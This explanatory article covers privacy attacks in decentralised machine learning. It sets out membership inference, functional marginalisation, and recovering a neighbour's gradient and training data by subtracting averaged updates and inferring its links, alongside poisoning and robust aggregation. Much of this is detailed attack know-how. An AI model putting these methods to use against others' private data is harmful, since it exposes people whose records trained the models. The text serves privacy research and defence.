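# Privacy leakage between neighbours in decentralised learning, and its trade-off with defence against poisoning

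## What do neighbours send each other in peer-to-peer learning, and who might misuse it?

In decentralised learning, many participants train one machine-learning model together without a central server and without pooling their data. Each participant, or client, holds a private dataset and its own copy of the model. It trains that copy a little, sends it to a few other clients (its neighbours), averages the copies they send with its own, and repeats. Researchers also call this peer-to-peer learning, gossip learning or decentralised federated learning.

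Decentralised learning exists because the data needed to train a good model often belongs to owners who cannot share it. *From Euclidean to Graph-Structured Data* (Bourgerie, Girdzijauskas and Fodor, 2026) describes two typical cases: phones, vehicles and sensors that each hold too little data to train well alone, and hospitals or banks that hold a lot of data but are not allowed to share it. In decentralised learning, each client keeps its records and sends its model to its neighbours. Because the model is trained on those records, a neighbour that receives it can try to recover them. A client can also try to corrupt a neighbour's next model through the model it sends.

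### One round of D-PSGD

The standard algorithm is decentralised parallel stochastic gradient descent (D-PSGD), which Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2017) analysed and tested in *Can Decentralized Algorithms Outperform Centralized Algorithms?* Their goal was faster training. A central server has to communicate with all *n* machines every round, while a D-PSGD machine communicates only with its neighbours. On slow networks, they measured training up to ten times faster than with centralised methods. Later papers claimed that decentralisation also improves privacy, but Pasquini, Raynal and Troncoso (2022) reviewed them in *On the (In)security of Peer-to-Peer Decentralized Machine Learning* and found that they asserted this without evidence.

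All clients start from the same parameters. In round *t*, client *i* draws a small random batch $\xi_i^t$ from its own data and computes the gradient, which is the direction in which the model's error on that batch rises fastest. It then moves its model $x_i^t$ a small step the other way, with step size $\eta$:

$$x_i^{t+1/2} = x_i^{t} - \eta\,\nabla F_i(x_i^{t};\xi_i^{t})$$

The client sends the result to every neighbour and receives theirs. Last, it takes a weighted average:

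$$x_i^{t+1} = \sum_{j} W_{ij}\,x_j^{t+1/2}$$

The weight $W_{ij}$ sets how much client *j* counts for client *i*. It is zero when the two are not neighbours, and it is the same in both directions. Each client's weights, including the one it gives itself, add up to 1.

The message is the model update $x_i^{t+1/2}$, which is the client's full list of parameters straight after local training. In *Exposing the Vulnerability of Decentralized Learning to Membership Inference Attacks* (Touat, Nicolas and colleagues, 2024), even a small image classifier has 124,000 parameters. Lian and colleagues wrote the algorithm with the averaging before the gradient step and noted that their analysis still holds if the two are swapped. The order hardly matters for privacy either, because in both cases a client sends its newest gradient step before it has been averaged with other clients' models. Many later versions,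 such as the one that *Noiseless Privacy-Preserving Decentralized Learning* (Biswas, Even and colleagues, 2024) builds on, let a client take several local steps before each exchange, so the update contains several gradients.

A toy example shows what neighbours send each other. Three clients are connected in a line, A–B–C, so A and C are not neighbours. Each client's model is a single number, and so is its whole dataset: 12 for A, 6 for B and 0 for C. A client's loss is half the squared distance between its model and its datum, so the gradient is the model minus the datum. The best common model is the mean, 6. Every model starts at 0, and the step size is 0.5. Each link has a weight of 1/3, and each client gives the remaining weight to its own model.

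| Client | Private datum | Update it sends | Model after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 6 | 2/3 · 6 + 1/3 · 3 = 5 |
| B | 6 | 3 | (6 + 3 + 0) / 3 = 3 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1/3 · 3 + 2/3 · 0 = 1 |

B now has A's update, which is 6. B also knows that everyone started at 0 and that the step size is 0.5, so A's gradient must have been −12 and A's datum must be 12. With real models, the gradient combines a whole batch of examples and B needs a proper attack to separate them, but B relies on the same kinds of information.

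A receives nothing directly from C, but in round two it receives 4.5 from B, which already includes a trace of C's first message. In this process, called gossip, information crosses the network hop by hop and weakens each time. Pasquini and colleagues calculate that in a chain of five clients that average with equal weights, the fifth client's update reaches the first at 1/54 of its strength.

### Communication graphs and consensus distance

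The communication graph shows which clients exchange models with each other. Four shapes recur in the research. In a ring, every client has two neighbours. In a torus, a grid whose edges wrap round, every client has four. In a random regular graph, every client has the same number of neighbours, drawn at random. In a complete graph, every client exchanges models with every other client.

To measure how far apart the clients' models are, Pasquini and colleagues use the consensus distance, the average squared difference over all pairs of the *n* clients:

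$$C(t) = \frac{1}{n^2-n}\sum_{v}\sum_{u\neq v}\lVert x_v^t - x_u^t\rVert^2$$

The distance is zero when all models agree. In the toy case, the averaging step reduces it from 18 (models 6, 3, 0) to 8 (models 5, 3, 1). If A and C were also neighbours and all weights were 1/3, every model would become 3 and the distance would drop to zero in one step. Some papers define it differently. *Consensus Control for Decentralized Deep Learning* (Kong, Lin and colleagues, 2021) uses the mean squared distance to the average model, which gives 6 before the averaging step and 2.67 after. The two versions differ only by the factor $2n/(n-1)$, so they rise and fall together, but comparing figures across papers requires checking which version each one uses.

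How fast gossip brings the clients' models together depends on the eigenvalues of the weight matrix *W*. The largest is always 1. The next largest in absolute value, $\lambda$, is the factor by which the slowest-shrinking pattern of disagreement shrinks in one averaging step. The spectral gap $p = 1-\lambda^2$ is the minimum share of squared disagreement that each step removes. For the line of three, $\lambda$ is 2/3, so the squared disagreement falls to 4/9 of its value, from 18 to 8. According to Takezawa, Koloskova and Stich (2026), in *Improved Convergence Analysis of Topology Dependence in Decentralized SGD*, the gap for $n$ clients is 1 on a complete graph and shrinks roughly as $1/n$ on a torus and $1/n^2$ on a ring. On a ring with weights of 1/3, the gap is about 0.10 for 16 clients and 0.006 for 64. *Expanders* are also sparse but have no bottlenecks, and their gap stays constant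 as they grow, according to *Stability and Generalization for Decentralized Markov SGD* (2026). In simulations by Touat, Nicolas and colleagues, reshuffling the clients' positions every round mixed models much faster than a fixed graph with the same number of links.

Averaging pulls the models together, and local training pulls them apart again. The toy case eventually settles at 9, 6 and 3, rather than at 6 for everyone, because each round A's own datum pulls its model up by as much as averaging pulls it down. With a step size of 0.1, the models settle at 7, 6 and 5. Lian and colleagues proved that the disagreement between models fades to zero over a long run if the step size is chosen to suit the run's length. Until then, each client's model leans towards its own data and its close neighbours' data, which can reveal information about that data to an attacker.

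In 2021 Kong and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and compared a ring, which is a sparse graph, with exact averaging. The ring lost half a point of accuracy with 16 clients (92.4% against 92.9%) and about three points with 64 (89.6% against 92.7%). Older theory predicted a larger loss because it assumed that every pattern of disagreement between clients fades as slowly as the slowest one, at a rate set by the graph's spectral gap. Takezawa and colleagues' newer bound gives each pattern its own rate, which explains why the graph matters little in most experiments when clients hold similar data. The spectral gap still matters when their data differ a lot. Designers therefore have good reason to keep graphs sparse and accept that clients will disagree for much of the training.

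### The comparison with federated learning

Federated learning, the older and more widely used arrangement, uses a server. In its standard form, federated averaging, the server picks some clients each round and sends them the current global model. The clients train it on their own data and return their trained models. The server averages these, giving more weight to clients with more data, and the average becomes the next global model.

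The server therefore sees every participating client's update, while the clients see only averages. Without a server, each client sees part of what the server would have seen. The table assumes that all *n* clients take part and average with equal weights.

| Arrangement | What a client receives each round | Who can read one client's update | Weight of one sender in a client's next model |
|---|---|---|---|
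| Federated | the average of all updates | the server | 1/*n* |
| Ring | 2 individual updates | 2 neighbours | 1/3 |
| Torus | 4 individual updates | 4 neighbours | 1/5 |
| Complete graph | *n* − 1 individual updates | every other client | 1/*n* |

On a complete graph, D-PSGD computes the same thing as federated averaging, as Pasquini and colleagues point out, but every client receives the updates that federated averaging sends only to the server. On a sparse graph, few clients can read a given update, but each of them has far more influence on its neighbours' models than a federated client has on the global model. Researchers disagree about whether federated or decentralised learning leaks more, and the answer depends partly on whether the attacker is the server or another client.

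### Clients who read and clients who write

An honest-but-curious client follows the protocol but tries to infer its neighbours' private data from what it receives. Other clients can't detect this from its behaviour, which is the same as an honest client's. A Byzantine client may send anything to damage or steer the others' models. A model update sent for this purpose is called a poisoned model. In the toy case, if C sends 300 instead of 0, B's average rises from 3 to 103. Plain averaging doesn't limit how far one client can shift the result.

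Ye, Zhu and Ling (2023), in *On the Tradeoff between Privacy Preservation and Byzantine-Robustness in Decentralized Learning*, assume that any client may be curious, that some are also Byzantine, and that nobody knows which. Because a Byzantine client can also lie about its data, they define success as a low average loss over the honest clients alone. They must also assume that the honest clients would stay connected without the Byzantine ones, since otherwise an attacker could split them into groups that never hear from each other. An attacker can also use what it sends to learn more from what it receives. Pasquini and colleagues' active attackers send crafted models that make the victim's next update more revealing.

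Privacy depends heavily on whether attackers work together. Ye and colleagues assume that all curious clients can pool what they receive, which amounts to an eavesdropper on every link. Biswas and colleagues assume no collusion and a closed network of verified members, such as a group of hospitals. These assumptions are reasonable for hospitals but unrealistic for an open network, where one person can pose as many clients (a Sybil attack). A protection that holds under these assumptions may fail once two neighbours share what they receive.

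Privacy also depends on who links to whom. D-PSGD does not specify this, and advocates count it as an advantage that clients may choose their neighbours. Pasquini and colleagues observe that an attacker can use this freedom to link to a particular victim, or to link to everyone and see what a federated server would see. Clients who know whom to trust can protect themselves by refusing links from strangers. Enforcing a safe graph on everyone else requires a coordinator who knows the whole network, and a dishonest coordinator could arrange the graph to its own advantage.

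### Two attacks, two protections, and the conflict

*Membership inference* is the task of deciding whether a given record was in a client's training data. It is possible because models usually make smaller errors on records they were trained on. If every patient in a hospital's training set has the same disease, finding out that a person's record is in the set reveals their diagnosis.

*Gradient inversion* goes further and reconstructs the training examples themselves. The attacker needs a gradient and the parameters at which the client computed it, and searches for inputs that would have produced that gradient. B did this by hand when it worked out A's 12.

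*Differential privacy* is a guarantee that the output of a computation hardly depends on any one record. A randomised procedure *M* is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one record and any set *S* of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S] + \delta$$

Smaller values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ mean stronger privacy. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0$, no output is more than about 2.7 times as likely with the record as without it. The stricter client-level version lets *D* and *D′* differ in one client's entire dataset. Clients usually get the guarantee by capping the size of each gradient and adding random Gaussian noise before sending anything.

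*Secure aggregation* is a cryptographic protocol that reveals the sum or average of several updates but hides the individual updates. In a common design, every pair of clients agrees on a secret random number. One client adds it to its update and the other subtracts it, so the numbers cancel in the sum. Secure aggregation is a special case of multi-party computation, in which several parties jointly compute a function of their private inputs and learn only the result.

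The usual defence against poisoning is robust aggregation, in which the client replaces the plain average with a rule that limits the influence of outliers. If B takes the median of its three numbers, 6, 3 and C's poisoned 300, it gets 6, and the attack has almost no effect. If the clients use secure aggregation, however, B learns only that the numbers average 103, so it can neither take a median nor tell which client sent the poisoned number. If A instead protects its update with noise that typically shifts it by a hundred or more in either direction, B's rule has to handle an honest client's number that may lie as far out as the poisoned one.

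In *GISKARD*, Touat, Sabater and colleagues (2026) describe a general conflict between robust rules, which have to inspect and compare individual contributions, and privacy mechanisms, which exist to hide them. The conflict may depend on who does the inspecting, since multi-party computation can in principle compare numbers that no single party gets to see, though it requires far more computation and messages. In plain D-PSGD, each node inspects its neighbours' updates itself. B can reject C's 300 only because it reads every update it receives, including A's 6, from which it has already worked out A's data.

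## Can a neighbour tell which records a client trained on?

A neighbour can usually do better than guessing, and in some experiments it was almost always right. It runs a record through the model it has just received from the client and checks whether the model performs suspiciously well on it. A client in federated learning could run the same check on the global model, but there the other clients' updates dilute what the model has memorised from any one client's records.

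The model update a client sends to its neighbours includes its newest gradient step, not yet averaged with other clients' updates. The rest of the update also fits data held near the client better than data held further away, because the influence of each client's data weakens with every hop of gossip. Pasquini and colleagues call this effect *local generalisation*.

### Why a distant client's influence fades

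The factor of 54 in their five-client chain comes from four averaging steps. If we number the clients 1 to 5 along the chain, each one averages its model with its neighbours' models at equal weights, so clients 2, 3 and 4 average three models and clients 1 and 5 average two.

Suppose client 5 sends out an update. Client 4 averages it with two other models, so it makes up 1/3 of client 4's new model. Client 3 receives that model a round later and again averages three, which leaves 1/9. Client 2 reduces it to 1/27. Client 1 averages only two models, its own and client 2's, and so halves what is left:

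$$\frac{1}{3}\cdot\frac{1}{3}\cdot\frac{1}{3}\cdot\frac{1}{2}=\frac{1}{54}$$

Client 2's update, by comparison, enters client 1's model after one round with a weight of 1/2. After four rounds, the first updates from clients 1 to 5 make up 31%, 37%, 22%, 8% and 2% of client 1's model, respectively. Federated averaging would give each of them 20% from the first round. Client 1 also adds a new training step on its own data every round.

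Pasquini and colleagues checked the effect by running client 1's model on each client's training data. The model's average loss was higher on data from clients farther from client 1, and membership tests exploit this kind of difference.

### The test, and a fair comparison with federated learning

Their test uses a score called label-informed entropy. The neighbour knows the record and its correct label *y*. It runs the record through the received model, which assigns a probability $P(y')$ to every possible label $y'$, and computes

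$$M(P,y) = -(1-P(y))\log P(y)\;-\sum_{y'\neq y}P(y')\log(1-P(y'))$$

The score is close to zero when the model is confident and correct. With three labels, it is about 0.02 if the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 and each of the others 0.05. It is about 0.76 if the model gives the correct label 0.4 and each of the others 0.3. If the model gives a wrong label 0.9 and the correct one 0.05, the score is about 4.9. Ordinary entropy does not depend on which label is correct, so it is the same in the first and last cases.

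If the score is below a threshold, the neighbour guesses that the record was in the training set. Pasquini and colleagues measured how often this guess was right on equal numbers of training records and outside records, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. They set the threshold at its best possible value. Touat and colleagues, who use the same test, compute that value from the victim's own training data, so a real neighbour could not set it exactly. The results therefore show the best this test can do with a single threshold.

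The researchers trained ResNet20, a 20-layer image classifier, on three photograph datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL10. Every client received a random, equal share of the data. The communication graphs were tori, random regular graphs and a real social network of 32 people with an average of 5.74 links each. Results for each setting were averaged over 16 runs, each with a different randomly chosen client as the attacker. The attacker followed the protocol and knew nothing about the graph except who its own neighbours were.

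For the federated comparison, all clients took part in every round and trained on one batch, as in D-PSGD. The two methods still learn at different speeds, and a model that has trained for longer tends to leak more. Pasquini and colleagues therefore compared them at equal *generalisation error*, the gap between a model's accuracy on training data and on new data, rather than round by round. For decentralised learning, they computed this error for the average of all the clients' models.

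While the clients' models disagreed, a neighbour's membership test was more accurate than a federated client's. Even at the start of training, when the generalisation error was near zero and the federated model leaked almost nothing, the decentralised updates revealed membership. As the consensus distance fell to zero, leakage converged to the same level in both arrangements.

Leakage fell when each client had more neighbours. With 36 clients on random regular graphs, the test became less accurate as the number of neighbours rose from 3 to 6, 12 and 24. Tori of 64 and 128 clients leaked more than the torus of 36, since each client still had four neighbours but the average distance between clients was greater. Taking two or three local steps before each exchange also increased the leakage. The pattern held for a small neural network of 225,000 parameters, although its updates leaked less,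 and for a classifier of film reviews.

These results come as curves, without a table of accuracies, so they establish the direction of each effect better than its size.

### Subtracting the other neighbours' models

A decentralised client receives several individual models in the same round. Pasquini and colleagues' *functional marginalisation* attack uses these models to isolate the victim's contribution.

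Let *m* be the number of models the attacker holds, including its own. For a victim *v*, the attacker first estimates what the rest of the network has contributed to the victim's model, by adding up all the models it holds except the victim's and dividing by *m*:

$$r_v=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{u\neq v}x_u^{t+1/2}$$

It then subtracts this estimate from the victim's update and scales up the remainder:

$$\hat{x}_v=m\,\bigl(x_v^{t+1/2}-r_v\bigr)$$

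The result is a new model, and the attacker runs the entropy test on it instead of on the update it received. A rearrangement makes the effect easier to see. If $\bar{x}$ is the plain average of the other *m* − 1 models, the two formulas combine to

$$\hat{x}_v=\bar{x}+m\,\bigl(x_v^{t+1/2}-\bar{x}\bigr)$$

The attacker multiplies the difference between the victim's model and the others' average by *m*, then adds the result to that average. This amplifies whatever sets the victim's model apart.

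An attacker on a torus has four neighbours, so it holds five models, counting its own. Suppose each model is a single number, every client starts the round at about 10, and the victim's own data moves its model to 10.5. The other four models are 10, 10.1, 9.9 and 10, which add up to 40, so the estimate is 40/5 = 8. The attacker then computes 5 × (10.5 − 8) = 12.5. The victim's training moved its model by 0.5, but the attacker's version has moved by 2.5, so the victim's records should stand out more.

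Now suppose the clients' models differ. The victim again goes from 10 to 10.5, but the other four models are 6, 12, 7 and 9. They add up to 34, so the estimate is 6.8 and the result is 5 × (10.5 − 6.8) = 18.5. The victim is 2 above the others' average of 8.5. Only 0.5 of that gap comes from its latest training, and the other 1.5 was there before the round began. The attack multiplies both parts by five. In a neural network, such a large move can also produce a model that no longer classifies anything well.

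Marginalisation works best when the models nearly agree, because most of what then distinguishes the victim's model is its own recent training. When the models agree exactly, it adds nothing, because the formula returns the received model. In the experiments, marginalisation was often worse than testing the received model directly while the consensus distance was high, and its accuracy rose abruptly once the distance fell. On a torus of 36 clients trained on CIFAR-100, the direct test did best at a large consensus distance and marginalisation at a small one, and both improved as the models overfitted.

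The attacker can estimate the consensus distance from the updates it receives and choose the better attack each round. This requires no information from earlier rounds, so even a client that is only briefly a neighbour can do it.

### The objection that a federated server sees more

Ji, Heusdens and colleagues (2024), in *Re-Evaluating Privacy in Centralized and Decentralized Learning*, reached the opposite conclusion, that decentralised learning generally leaks less than federated learning. They measured leakage by mutual information, which is how much an attacker's observations reduce its uncertainty about a client's gradient, and averaged it over all pairs of attacker and victim.

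Their argument rests mostly on counting the gradients each party receives. A curious server receives every gradient and a curious neighbour only some, so average leakage is proportional to the share of possible links that exist. On a torus of 36 clients, each client is linked to 4 of the other 35, so average leakage is about 11% of the leakage to a server.

The two papers differ mainly in which attacker they compare with a curious neighbour. Pasquini and colleagues' membership experiments use a curious federated client, which sees only the average. Ji and colleagues use a curious server. Their inequality also covers an attacker that sees only the average of all gradients, which learns less than a decentralised neighbour does. They present this case as federated learning with secure aggregation, but a federated client whose server is honest receives the same information. Both papers therefore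 support the same ordering, in which the server learns the most, a decentralised neighbour less, and a federated client the least. Which arrangement is more private depends on whether the clients have a server they can trust.

Ji and colleagues' average also obscures how unevenly the leakage is spread across clients. The victim's four neighbours each see its whole update, while the other 31 clients are assumed to learn nothing, although gossip carries traces of the update further. A patient whose record is in a hospital's training set gains little from most other hospitals being unable to test for it.

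Their second objection is that the membership test Pasquini and colleagues used is unreliable. They ran two different tests on both arrangements and got inconsistent results. Pasquini and colleagues had expected stronger tests to raise the estimates for both arrangements and leave the gap between them about the same, but they did not check. This is a good reason to distrust the exact size of the gap. It casts less doubt on which arrangement leaks more, because that also follows from how much averaging each kind of attacker has to see through.

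### Changing graphs and mixing

Both papers assume a fixed graph and clients that exchange models at the same time. Touat and colleagues dropped both assumptions. They simulated 150 clients (60 for CIFAR-100) that each became active at their own intervals, and ran the entropy test on snapshots of every client's model, taken at regular intervals. Besides CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they used Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, and Purchase100, a table of customers' purchases.

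They also reported a stricter measure than accuracy, the share of training records the attacker identifies while wrongly flagging at most 1% of records not used in training. Guessing would identify 1%. The measure matters because an attacker that is certain about a few people can harm them even if its average accuracy is mediocre.

In the fixed version, each client kept the same two neighbours throughout. In the changing version, a client that woke up began by swapping places in the graph with a randomly chosen neighbour. The ranges in the table cover the four datasets.

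| Graph, two neighbours per client | Best accuracy of the trained models | Accuracy of the membership test | Training records caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 15.8–76.4% | 72.0–98.8% | 2.0–91.8% |
| Changing | 30.4–80.9% | 67.0–94.6% | 2.0–20.3% |

The changing graph gave better models and leaked less, which Touat and colleagues attribute to mixing. On a fixed ring, a client keeps averaging with the same two clients, whose models already resemble its own. When clients swap positions, they average with models from elsewhere, which moves every model closer to the overall average. Even so, a test that is right 67% to 95% of the time shows a serious leak. This is partly because the clients had little data and used it heavily. Splitting CIFAR-10 among 150 clients leaves each with at most 333 photographs, and each client made three passes over them before sharing its model.

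Touat and colleagues also tried 2, 5, 10 and 25 neighbours on CIFAR-10, and both accuracy and privacy improved with each increase. The advantage of changing the graph shrank as neighbours were added, because dense graphs are all close to complete and so differ little from each other. A changing graph with 10 neighbours did about as well as a fixed one with 25, with 2.5 times fewer models sent.

How a client handles incoming models also made a difference. In the basic gossip protocol, a client averages each model with its own as it arrives, trains on the result straight away, and sends its model to one neighbour. In the researchers' variant, a client averages all the models it has received at once, trains, and sends the result to all its neighbours. With five neighbours per client, the best model accuracy rose from 29.9–82.6% to 35.4–88.4%, and the membership test's accuracy fell slightly,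 from 63.5–94.1% to 62.7–92.9%. The share of training records identified at a 1% false-alarm rate hardly changed. The variant therefore mainly improves model accuracy, and it requires more messages.

Mixing protected the most exposed records much less. To measure the worst case, the researchers planted *canaries*, training records with deliberately wrong labels. A model can only predict these labels by memorising them, so canaries stand in for people whose data fits no general pattern. The attacker identified up to 100% of the canaries at a 1% false-alarm rate. Changing the graph lowered the worst result only slightly on most datasets, but the drop on Purchase100 was large.

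Clients with unusual datasets were also more exposed. When Touat and colleagues skewed the Purchase100 data so that clients held very different mixes of labels, the membership test did better in every round, and the best model accuracy fell from 77.4% to 52.4%. A client with unusual data moves its model further from the average each time it trains, and this shows in what it sends. Changing the graph narrowed this gap but never closed it.

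Touat and colleagues also found that generalisation error does not fully predict leakage. On Purchase100, models with the same error leaked very different amounts. Clients that overfitted early kept leaking after their generalisation improved, so the early peak seemed to set the level of leakage for the rest of training. This limits what the comparison at equal generalisation error can show, because two models can reach the same error after quite different training histories.

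### Stronger tests and weaker graph effects

A more recent experiment suggests that the graph may matter little when clients overfit badly. In *Topology-Aware Privacy Amplification in Decentralized Learning*, a master's thesis at Delft, Tomassen (2026) trained image classifiers on CIFAR-100 over rings, stars, grids, complete graphs, random regular graphs and graphs with randomly placed links. Each neighbour used the loss of the model it received to rank records by how likely the victim was to have trained on them, without any threshold from the victim's data. The AUC is the probability that this test ranks a random training record above a random outside record, so guessing gives 0.5. Without defences, it was about 0.97 to 0.99 on every kind of graph.

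That seems to contradict the finding that dense graphs leak less. The likely explanation is how much a client trains between exchanges. Links affect only the part of the model that comes from averaging, while the sender's latest training is sent in full on any graph. Pasquini and colleagues' clients trained on one batch of up to 256 records per round, so averaging shaped much of what they sent. Tomassen's clients made full passes over small datasets, which the thesis lists among its limitations, so the last round of training probably dominated what they sent. The thesis covers only one dataset and neighbours that do not pool what they see, so how general the result is remains unclear.

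All of these studies used tests that need little computation and apply the same threshold to every record. But some records are easy for any model, whether or not it trained on them, so these tests can mistake them for training records. The best tests correct for this with shadow models, typically hundreds of them, which the attacker trains to learn how a model behaves with and without a given record in its training data. This takes a lot of computation when a neighbour receives new models every round, which is why Touat and colleagues used canaries to estimate the worst case.

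*Imitative Membership Inference Attack* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that beat earlier ones while using less than 5% of the computation. It trains a small number of models to imitate the target, instead of training hundreds without reference to it. The test works on machine-learning models in general, so a neighbour could apply it to the updates it receives.

In *FedMIA*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) observed that most membership attacks on federated learning analyse only the target client's updates, and they designed one that also uses the other clients' updates. A decentralised client also has updates from several clients, and functional marginalisation already exploits them by subtraction. The accuracies measured so far should therefore count as a lower bound on what a determined neighbour can learn, except that those that rely on an ideal threshold overstate what that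 particular test would achieve in practice.

### Choosing neighbours

The studies suggest that a client is better off with more neighbours, because each one then receives a model that leans less towards the client's own data. But each added neighbour is also another client that sees the model. If 5% of clients are curious and a client picks neighbours at random, the chance that at least one of them is curious is about 10% with two neighbours and 40% with ten. Dense connections also help an attacker recover the victim's gradient, and sometimes the training examples from it.

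A graph that changes over time makes this trade-off sharper. Touat and colleagues measure how much each model leaks, but not how many clients receive it. On a fixed ring, only two clients ever see a given client's updates. If a ring of 150 clients were completely reshuffled every round, after 250 rounds each client would have sent at least one model to about 97% of the others, and a neighbour needs only one round to run the test.

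The better choice therefore depends on whom the client can trust. A hospital that knows its partners should keep fixed links to the ones it trusts, provided those partners are well connected to the rest of the network. Otherwise the group's models will drift away from everyone else's. In an open network, where a client has to assume that some neighbour is curious, more links and a changing graph reduce what each curious neighbour learns. In either case, the client can also train for fewer steps between exchanges and avoid overfitting early on, without anyone else's cooperation. Clients with rare records or unusual data benefit least from any of these choices.

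## When can a neighbour reconstruct a client's training data?

Gradient inversion can reconstruct a record the attacker has never seen, such as a scan from another hospital, whereas membership inference only tests whether a record the attacker already holds was in the training data. To reconstruct a record, the attacker usually needs a gradient and the parameters at which the victim computed it.

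Logistic regression, a very simple classifier, shows how much a gradient can contain. It multiplies each input value by a weight, adds a constant called the bias, and turns the result into a probability *p* that the label is 1. For a single training example with inputs *u* and label $\ell$ (0 or 1), the gradient has two parts:

$$\nabla_{\text{weights}}=(p-\ell)\,u,\qquad \nabla_{\text{bias}}=p-\ell$$

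Dividing the weights' part of the gradient by the bias's part gives *u* exactly. On deeper networks, most attacks instead start from random images, compute the gradient they would produce at the victim's parameters, and adjust the images until that gradient matches the victim's. With the wrong parameters, even the true images would not produce a matching gradient.

### Recovering the gradient by subtraction

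A federated server has both ingredients, because it sends out the parameters and gets back what the client made of them. A neighbour receives only the update $x_v^{t+1/2}$ from its victim *v*. If it can also find the model $x_v^t$ from which the victim started the round, rearranging the training step gives the gradient:

$$\nabla F_v(x_v^t;\xi_v^t)=\frac{x_v^t-x_v^{t+1/2}}{\eta}$$

Pasquini and colleagues identify three situations in which the neighbour knows the starting model exactly.

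One case is the first round, when all clients start from the same parameters. B used this to work out A's 12 in the toy example. Clients could prevent it by starting from different parameters, though this may make learning harder.

A neighbour can also learn the victim's model through consensus, because once all models agree, its own model is the same as the victim's. Pasquini and colleagues call this unavoidable, since the algorithm works towards consensus. Near-agreement is less useful, however, because the formula divides any mismatch between the models by the step size. With a step size of 0.1, a disagreement of 0.01 in one parameter causes an error of 0.1 in the gradient. The toy clients settle at 9, 6 and 3, so they never agree. If B uses its own 6 in place of A's 9 when A's update of 10.5 arrives, it gets a gradient of −9 instead of −3 and wrongly concludes that A's datum is 15.

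The remaining situation can arise in any round after the first. The victim's starting model is the average of the updates it held at the end of the previous round. An attacker linked to all of the victim's neighbours received the same updates, so it can compute that average.

Suppose that A is the attacker, B is the victim, and A now also has a link to C. In round one the clients send 6, 3 and 0, and B's next model is their average, 3. Real clients draw a new batch every round, so let B's next datum be 10. Its gradient is 3 − 10 = −7, and with a step size of 0.5 it sends 3 + 3.5 = 6.5. A has kept last round's messages, so it proceeds as follows:

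1. It averages them: (6 + 3 + 0)/3 = 3.
2. It subtracts and rescales: (3 − 6.5)/0.5 = −7.
3. It solves for the datum: 3 − (−7) = 10.

Without the link to C, A would not have the 0 and could not complete step 1. If it substituted its own model, 5, it would get a gradient of −3 and a datum of 8.

How often an attacker is in this position depends on the graph. On a complete graph, every client is in it. On a ring of more than three clients, or a torus with sides longer than three, two neighbours of the same client are never linked to each other, so a single attacker is never in it. On a ring, two attackers can reach it together if they are the victim's two neighbours and share what they receive. Where clients choose their own neighbours, an attacker can ask for the links it lacks.

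Reshuffling the graph does not rule out the attack, because the attack needs messages from only two consecutive rounds. An attacker that has these links and breaks the protocol can also replace the victim's starting model with one it chooses (the state-override attack).

### Working out who the victim's neighbours are

To recompute the average, the attacker must know which updates went into it. D-PSGD does not reveal a client's neighbour list, but an attacker linked to all of the victim's neighbours can infer it. In Pasquini and colleagues' method, the attacker averages different groups of last round's updates and finds the average closest to the victim's new update. For the right group, the difference between the two should be only the victim's latest training step, which is small.

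Suppose that in the last round the attacker sent 2, the victim sent 4, and two other clients, X and Y, sent 9 and 17. The victim now sends 5.2. The attacker knows that the victim's average included the 2 and the 4, but not whether it included the 9 or the 17, so it has four groups to try.

| Updates in the group | Average | Distance from 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 4 | 3 | 2.2 |
| 2, 4, 9 | 5 | 0.2 |
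| 2, 4, 17 | 7.67 | 2.47 |
| 2, 4, 9, 17 | 8 | 2.8 |

The victim is linked to X but not to Y, and it started the round at 5. The attacker can confirm this over several rounds, or by running the inversion and checking whether it produces recognisable images.

The method relies on the training step being small compared with the differences between clients' models. If the victim had moved from 5 to 7.7 in one step, the attacker would have picked the wrong group. When the models nearly agree, the groups are hard to tell apart, but choosing the wrong one matters less because every group's average is close to the right one. The number of groups doubles with every extra neighbour, so an attacker with many neighbours would want a faster method than trying them all, such as fitting the averaging weights by least squares.

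### What the attacker gets back

Pasquini and colleagues ran the subtraction against a victim with two neighbours, the attacker and an honest client also linked to the attacker. The victim trained on batches of 16 CIFAR-10 photographs. Applying an existing search-based inversion method to the recovered gradient produced recognisable versions of the photographs. They show a selection of images and give no average score, so the experiment demonstrates that the attack works but doesn't measure how often. The attacker's results should be as good as a federated server's, because it has the same gradient and parameters.

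Biswas and colleagues tested reconstruction from the first round on a larger scale, to motivate their own protection. They gave each of 100 clients 16 images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Each client trained LeNet, a small image classifier, and sent its full model to its neighbours. The attackers used ROG, an inversion attack that turns gradients into pictures with the help of neural networks trained in advance. The paper shows some of the 1,600 reconstructed images, and these closely resemble the originals. The experiment assumed that the attackers knew the labels, which is a mild assumption because an attacker can often read them off the gradient of the network's last layer. The attackers needed no special position in the graph because every client knew the starting model.

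In that experiment the clients made five passes over their images before sending anything. Subtraction then gives the total change over several steps, and the attacker does not know the parameters at which the client took the later steps. *NL-SME* (2025) addresses this problem for a federated server that has a client's model from before and after local training. A neighbour has the same information once it has recomputed the starting model. The method improved reconstructions by averaging the gradients of its candidate images over two sets of parameters instead of one. Several local steps therefore make inversion harder but do not prevent it, and they also make membership inference easier.

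Large batches mix the gradients of many examples together, but this now offers much less protection than it used to. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, report that earlier attacks working from a single round recovered only about half of a batch of 100, even when the attacker controlled the network's parameters. Their attack borrows from erasure-correcting codes, in which each recovered piece of a damaged message helps to recover others. With this attack, an attacker that only observes an honestly trained network recovers 94–100% of ImageNet batches of up to 128 images, exactly and with their labels. They tested it on federated learning with one training step per round. A neighbour that has recovered a single-step gradient by subtraction has the same information, so batches of 16 are no longer the limit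 of what it can reconstruct.

### Reconstructing data from clients further away

El Mrini, Cyffers and Bellet (2024) showed in *Privacy Attacks in Decentralized Learning* that an attacker can often also reconstruct the data of clients that are not its direct neighbours. Gossip weakens a client's influence with every hop, but an attacker that knows the averaging weights can undo the averaging.

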